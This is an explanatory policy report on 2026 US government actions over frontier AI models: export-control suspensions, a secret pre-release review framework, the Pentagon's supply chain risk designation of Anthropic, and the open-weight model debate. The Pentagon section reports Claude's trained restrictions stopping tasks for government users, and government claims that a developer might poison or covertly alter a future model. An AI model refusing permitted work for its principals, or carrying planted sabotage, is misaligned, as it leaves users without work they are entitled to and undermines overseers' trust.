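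The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter does not need their formal agreement, and that this letter had no interagency review. Imposing a licence requirement can therefore involve fewer officials than granting a licence.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to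 require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

### Whether an answer is an export

The order also depended on whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in Toronto types a prompt and reads the model's reply, which no court had decided. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains why the government's position is doubtful.

The letter covered two kinds of export. The first is sending the model out of the country, but an ordinary user of a hosted model never receives the model itself. The second is a *deemed export*, in which someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and the law treats this as a shipment to that person's home country. Releasing technology means revealing it, and BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" does not count. A Fable user sees a prompt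 and a reply, but not the weights, design or source code.

BIS's old opinions on cloud computing also favour Anthropic, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website. Members of the House would also have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January if they thought BIS already had authority over remote access.

The government could reply that distillation turns access into release. If a competitor can collect enough answers to rebuild much of the model, then Anthropic is revealing its technology a little at a time. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison works well for ordinary users but less well for a company sending millions of requests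 through thousands of accounts, because distillation on that scale is a known practice. Even so, a control aimed at distillation would not need to cover a Canadian lawyer asking about a contract.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, suggested another basis for the order. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled goods, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be a controlled export. This avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But the letter controlled the models and did not mention answers. The theory would also justify banning only dangerous answers, unless Fable's filters were too weak to separate them from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

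Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. Lutnick lifted the requirement a week later, leaving little for a court to block, so whether the letter was lawful may stay unsettled until BIS sends another like it. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. When BIS restricted rented computing power in November, it attached the licence requirement to the chips, so it did not have to rely on the legal theory behind the June letter.

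### The next model

On 25 June, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration believed that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

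OpenAI agreed, and opened the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making this kind of process "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

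Accounts also differed on whether OpenAI had needed permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed to section 3(c) of the executive order. No published rule required permission, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models after reportedly refusing a request. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

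### A framework that the public cannot read

The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Large developers had read the rules but most open-source developers had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which also describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups calling for the rules to be published.

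The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal government communications.

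The government has a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to the rules on how long a review may last, who can become a trusted partner or what a company can do if it is rejected. The third exemption also seems a poor fit for a document that companies outside the government have read.

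### The case that this is licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Congress never gave it that authority. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner adds that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether a developer that joins may share a model with foreign governments.

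Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries about what else officials could do in secret. They could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. They could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. He offers no evidence that any of this has happened.

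People with other politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, described the system as "de facto involuntary licensing" on the day of OpenAI's preview. Sacks had reportedly raised that danger in May, before defending the letter in June.

Conner's argument relies heavily on two cases from one month, before the framework existed, and the government could still have settled into a lighter routine. Whether the arrangement is called licensing matters less than the protections companies lack under it. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, expect a decision, learn the reasons for a refusal and appeal. OpenAI had to satisfy officials without any of these protections, and in that respect an informal licensing system may be worse for a developer than a formal one.

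### Heath's "Chokepoint State"

The legal scholar Heath had criticised the executive order in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* before Lutnick sent his letter. Heath first argues that a compulsory review of AI models would need a basis in statute. Trump cited none, so courts would quickly have stopped such a review. A voluntary scheme avoids the courts, but only works if the companies want to join.

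Heath thinks the largest AI companies, which have staked billions of dollars on the technology, would like the government to protect their position. Under the order, agencies design the framework "with AI developers", and the text mentions no other group. A leading company can therefore help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, and gain some legitimacy from working with the government, while smaller competitors are left out.

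The government gains control over who gets the technology. The NSA can designate a model based on a secret test. The 30 days then run until the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though much of the press had assumed they ran until public release. The order sets no date for public release, so officials and a developer could keep a model within a chosen circle indefinitely. Because the order does not define a trusted partner, a company that wants to be one has to stay on good terms with officials. Heath cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which was already urging companies to approach the agencies early.

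Heath's name for this way of governing comes from Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect. An administration that controls access to a few essential places can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules for everyone who depends on them. An agency issuing ordinary regulations usually has to publish a draft, consider comments and defend the result in court. When there are only a few developers, officials can get much the same result through private agreements. A company that has agreed to a request has little to sue over, and nobody else may know what it agreed to.

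The events of June support the second half of this argument better than the first. Lutnick did bypass rulemaking, and the courts had no time to rule. But Heath expected the leading companies to welcome the arrangement, and within weeks two of Anthropic's models were offline and OpenAI was complaining in public, so the partnership was less comfortable than he described, at least at first. The report that large developers saw the framework while open-source developers did not is better evidence for his view that insiders would benefit.

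### In defence of acting fast

Supporters of the letter can argue that waiting would have been reckless, because a rule with public comment takes months and a working jailbreak can spread in hours. The government can switch a model back on, as it did after 18 days, but nobody can recall an exploit that a criminal has already written. Publishing the evidence would have taught others the technique. Export lawyers can add, as Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software. By Sacks's account, the letter was a last resort after Anthropic had turned down a request.

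This argument can be strong even if the shutdown is unlikely to prevent an attack. If the shutdown cost $1 billion and the cyberattack it might prevent would cost $100 billion, the shutdown would be worth it if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing the attack. An official may reasonably believe the chance is that high without being able to prove it.

The calculation depends heavily on the disputed facts. If other models give an attacker the same help, removing Fable prevents almost nothing, however damaging the attack would be. An official who doesn't have to show anyone the evidence can also claim a 1% chance for nearly any model, including one made by a company the president dislikes.

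On 26 May, after the cancelled signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that the need for speed was a reason to have rules. They wrote that a government without an orderly process would respond to the next AI threat with whatever it could put together under pressure, and would probably overreach. The letter came 17 days later. A process agreed in advance can also be fast. Judges, for example, issue emergency orders within hours and hear the other side soon afterwards.

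### Due process where a few companies hold the control

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it acts through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power days before the letter arrived. The main proposals would add specific safeguards that were missing in June.

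| Safeguard | What happened in June | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A standard known in advance | The letter gave no threshold | BIS publishes technical criteria in an export-control category for new technologies (Mayer Brown) |
| An independent finding of danger | Commerce relied on its own assessment | Third-party testing before the government blocks a model (Amodei) |
| Reasons and evidence | Anthropic received no specific details in writing | Mandatory disclosure (Conner) |
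| A time limit | The requirement had no stated end | A power to restrict models only temporarily (Conner) |
| Review by someone else | A customer sued, and Lutnick lifted the order a week later | Access to the courts, and possibly a congressional override (Conner) |

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would score near the bottom on the first measure. A shared scale would have made the dispute between the two sides more concrete. But companies that sell models benefit from low scores, so someone else should probably do the scoring.

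Conner mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to write such rules. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Most of these safeguards begin with a formal order that someone can disclose, time and challenge. They would have helped Anthropic on 12 June but done less for OpenAI, which agreed to a request. To cover such cases, Congress could require officials to report any request that a developer delay or limit a model, even if the developer agrees.

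## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

In June 2026 the US government wanted Anthropic to restrict its models more tightly than the company thought necessary. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a risk to national security. Anthropic's control of the model had let it set limits on a state, but the state could punish it for doing so.

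### Two limits and one demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and strike a target without a human decision. The Pentagon seems to have had no complaint for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

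That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a contract term that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's warning about its product, while the surveillance argument is a judgement about what the state should be allowed to do.

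On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the Pentagon needed a company the first would label too dangerous to use. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

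That month Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the dispute was less about any planned use than about who would decide which uses were permitted.

### What the designations did

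On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump and Hegseth each used social media to announce a ban. On 4 March, Anthropic received two formal letters, each based on a different law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. These four orders differed in scope, and the courts have treated them differently.

| Order | What it prohibited | Position in November 2026 |
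|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Any federal agency using Anthropic's technology | California court ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's post | Any military contractor doing any business with Anthropic | California court ruled it unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under a 2010 law | Anthropic supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | California court ruled it unlawful |
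| Designation under a 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors using Claude in the department's information systems | Appeals court upheld it, 2–1; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury stopped using it the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth expected the company to keep serving the military in the meantime.

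The damage spread to customers the formal designations did not cover. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about associating with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from Pentagon-related customers and several billion dollars in 2026. A preliminary injunction on 26 March limited the losses.

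If both courts' rulings stand, other agencies can buy Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But a contractor may find it hard to keep that work separate from its Pentagon work, especially if it has used Claude to write software that it sells to all its customers. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

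### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's four-page justification, cited Anthropic's hostility "through the press" as one reason that the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the same limits had been in force for two years without anyone recording a supply chain risk. Michael had also emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, to say, "I think we are very close here."

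Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot read users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon must test and approve a new version before it replaces the old one. Anthropic could have explained this if it had received notice, so Lin ruled that the lack of notice violated its right to due process. The government later dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

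The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as a law about covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the Pentagon to consider milder measures, and she found no sign that it had. The Pentagon's own regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

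### The appeals ruling and the dissent

Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The 2018 law is broader than the one Lin considered because the risk can come from "any person", including someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

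The majority reasoned that a supplier that can shape its model's behavior can also make the model fail its user. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation then under way abroad. The Pentagon was therefore unsure that Claude would perform as needed. On this view, the supplier's intent hardly matters, because a soldier who needs an answer is no better off if the model refuses on principle than if an enemy has tampered with it.

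This argument has some force, because a buyer cannot read a model's weights the way it can read a contract, and tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The incidents behind the argument seem to support it less well in Lin's account. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation but did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

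The argument also applies to developers that accept "all lawful uses", since any developer can alter its next model. The government itself told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly change Claude whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the risk. The remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors is its open refusal, which is poor evidence that a company would commit secret sabotage, though it is fair evidence that the company's values may affect how its model behaves.

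The majority accepted that the constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the talks broke down. The two courts drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same events. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the demand, so Hegseth's announcement a day later could have been a response to either. The majority also rejected the due process claim because Anthropic had received prompt notice of the decision and then a fair chance to contest it.

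Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. She disagreed with the majority over the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.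 The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

### When a refusal limits the state

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI for these purposes elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence. But Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so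 OpenAI's safeguards presumably had to allow any lawful use.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

A refusal blocks a use only if every capable supplier refuses. If each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing and decides independently, the chance that the state goes without is 50% with one supplier and about 3% (0.5<sup>5</sup>) with five. Suppliers may not decide independently, because punishing the first company to refuse gives the others a reason to accept the government's terms. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in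 a personal capacity.

The quality of Anthropic's models may have protected the company more than its contract did, because a government that depends on the best model has to be careful about how it treats the developer. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designations in court, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model and White House officials discussed working with the company on it.

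A government can reduce its dependence on an AI developer by running models on its own computers. But Claude already ran on military systems that Anthropic could not access, and the Pentagon still objected to what the company might have trained into it. To remove the developer's influence, the Pentagon would have to retrain the model or build its own.

### Private vetoes and public authority

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions that belong to the president and the American people. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company's views on war may be eccentric or self-interested. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. During an attack, that would make a private executive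 part of the chain of command. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over lawful uses of it.

One reply is that Anthropic did not overrule anyone, because it stated its terms and was willing to lose the business. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Another reply is that the executive is only one part of a democracy. Congress has not decided how far the government may use AI for surveillance, and under an "all lawful uses" term the Pentagon would usually be the first to interpret what the law allows, often in secret. Suppliers' refusals may also matter more if AI replaces the soldiers and officials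 whose cooperation a coup now requires.

Both the objection and the first reply depend on the number of suppliers. If several companies offer comparable models, one company's refusal is an ordinary business decision that hardly limits the state. If only one company has the model the military needs, its refusal does limit the state, but it is also the private veto that Hegseth described. Congress could avoid this dilemma by legislating on both uses. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and the legislators who wrote it would be accountable to voters.

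## Open-weight models, which no one can recall

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide within hours. This was possible because Anthropic controlled the weights. No government or company could do the same to Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, introduced K3 in mid-July and released its weights around the end of the month. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* describes K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-weight model released up to that point.

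K3's performance approached that of American frontier models, and its release led technology companies to campaign against limits on open-weight models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. The companies had reason to expect limits. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3.

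### What publication ends and what remains

The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards built into them.

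A developer that keeps a model private today can still publish it next year, but it cannot take back a model it has published. Waiting too long delays users' access by some months, while publishing too early may cause harm that nobody can undo. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is unclear. It could also become an excuse for never publishing anything, so a developer that waits should say what evidence would persuade it to publish.

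Some control survives publication, though most of it belongs to companies other than the developer.

| Who can act | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Test the model, leave out dangerous knowledge, delay or cancel the release | It gets one chance per model |
| Sites that distribute the files, such as Hugging Face | Delete the files or ask users to identify themselves | Other sites and private copies |
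| Cloud companies that run the model for customers | Filter requests, check customers, close accounts | Customers can go elsewhere or rent bare chips |
| Owners and sellers of chips | Refuse to rent or sell the hardware | The work needs few chips |
| Businesses that build products on the model | Add their own safeguards, because courts can hold them liable for harm | Criminals do not worry about lawsuits |

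Hardware is an obstacle for some users. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 35 of them. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), so few people could run one at home.

Renting is much cheaper. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, 35 H100s cost $70 an hour, which a criminal group could easily afford. The cloud company would see a small customer running a finished model, as thousands of ordinary businesses do. The November rule on rented computing power would not apply, because it starts at about 758 H200s and K3 fits on 20. Compute therefore has more effect on how much an attacker can do at once than on whether they can use the model. Smaller open models run on a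 laptop or phone, where nobody else has any control.

### How far open models trail

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from those that suit a technically minded beginner to those that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

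The institute also measured how much of a complete attack the models could carry out without help. One of its simulated company networks has about 20 machines, and breaking into it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model that was seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

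Together, the tests give a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to be narrowing. AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. The estimate covers only cyber capability. For AI in general, an earlier AISI report gave a lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

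K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, to see how far it could get towards a working exploit. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and K3 could not manage the hardest levels, according to The Decoder. K3 did not refuse to help with the attacks.

These figures give a wide range of dates for when an open-weight model might match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. If open models are four to seven months behind it, they will match it between early August and early November 2026. But Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit writing. If open models stay four to seven months behind the trend, they will take 11 to 14 months to match it, which means between March and June 2027.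 AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by frontier models.

### Using the lag to prepare

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls this lag an "adaptation buffer". A new capability first appears in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap and widespread. She argues that society should use the time in between to prepare, because trying to stop the spread altogether is unrealistic and would require authoritarian measures. AISI likewise describes the lag as time to prepare cyber defences.

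Suppose a closed model learns to break into a common kind of industrial controller, and an open-weight model can do it six months later. Replacing the vulnerable controllers takes nine months. If the work starts on the day the closed model appears, some factories will be exposed for three months:

exposed time = time to build the defence − lag = 9 − 6 = 3 months

The buffer is too short to protect every factory, but it removes about 89% of the exposure if engineers replace the controllers at a steady rate. At that rate, two thirds of the factories will be safe when the open model arrives. Over the next three months, an average of one sixth of all the factories will be exposed, which comes to half a month per factory. If the open model had appeared on the first day, the average factory would have been exposed for four and a half months.

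A defence that works only when it is complete, such as a new vaccine, benefits less. Everyone stays exposed for three months instead of nine, a reduction of two thirds.

Defenders can close the remaining gap by starting three months before the closed model's release, if the developer warns them, or by working one and a half times as fast. Starting late widens the gap. Most organisations could not use a model of Mythos Preview's class until Fable 5 came out two months after it. If they needed such a model to find their flaws, a nine-month defence would have left them exposed for five months. The gap also depends on the lag. The work would finish a month early with a ten-month lag, the top of AISI's range for 2025, but five months late with a four-month lag, the bottom of its latest range.

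The buffer may also offer less protection than this. Thieves could copy a closed model's weights, and some attackers will get past its safeguards long before an open equivalent exists. A long buffer also doesn't help defenders who lack the staff to use it, such as the open-source volunteers who had fixed only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

Toner's argument supports keeping frontier models closed and releasing open models some months behind them. If the leading developers published their best models on the first day, there would be no buffer in which to prepare, but if nobody ever published older models, the public would still be missing the benefits of openness long after most of the preparation was done. The argument is harder to apply to capabilities that will take years to defend against.

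### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, in Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia and two dozen other companies and organisations asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. PPC Land counted 77 signatory organisations. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's signature was a surprise because Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) only days earlier.

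The letter's economic case is strong. Start-ups and universities can build on a good model without paying to train one, and companies can keep their data and customised models instead of depending on one supplier. Competition also lowers prices. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude and estimates it would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek at the developer's advertised price. Some safety research requires the weights, including part of AISI's work on how models function internally.

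The letter accepts that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models are also risky, because they make a few providers single points of failure. The June shutdown is a good example, since it would not have affected a company running an open model on its own servers.

On security, the letter compares open weights with open-source software, in which many people look for flaws and repair them. The comparison is partly right, because outsiders can test an open model thoroughly and publish what they find, which is much harder with a hosted one. But nobody can read billions of weights and correct them the way a programmer corrects a line of code. The letter also argues, correctly, that defenders need models as good as the attackers', but a programme of restricted access can provide those models to defenders first.

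Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret. His second fear is misuse, and he thinks open models may carry more of that risk. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing AI.

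Amodei supports tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects the reverse, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. If the defence takes three years, a six-month buffer leaves people exposed for two and a half. The adaptation buffer therefore protects much better against hacking than against biological weapons. AISI's cyber results also do not show how far open models trail in biology.

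Each side has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks has warned that extra scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture by the largest companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. However, Amodei rejected a ban on American businesses using Anthropic's cheap Chinese competitors, which is the measure that would most obviously have protected his company.

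The two sides are closer than the argument in July suggested, since both oppose a general ban and want targeted action against unlawful distillation. They differ over compulsory testing, whose effect depends on how the tests are designed. If an open model and a closed model hosted behind good filters have the same dangerous ability, both fail when the regulator tests them without filters. Only the open one fails when they are tested with filters, because users can remove its filters. A rule that applies the same test to open and closed models could therefore prohibit the most capable open ones. That may be the right result for a model that can help make a pandemic virus, but Congress should decide it explicitly.

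Amodei says such tests would have to cover developers worldwide and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them. He thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons because China would be in danger too.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release as a middle way, in which a developer widens access in steps as evidence about the risks comes in, while society invests in its defences. This suits the adaptation buffer because the developer can delay the last step until the defences are ready. It offers less protection if a competitor publishes a similar model without waiting.

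Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks that an American ban on open models would make the world less safe, since other countries would use Chinese models instead. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers of open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, paid only on delivery. He also suggests that closed developers sell the right to distil their models. He argues that the US and China would agree on common rules more easily if both had frontier open models, because each would give up something comparable. The plan depends on finding safeguards that people cannot easily remove, and it would not affect Chinese models already in use.

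### Depending on someone else's weights

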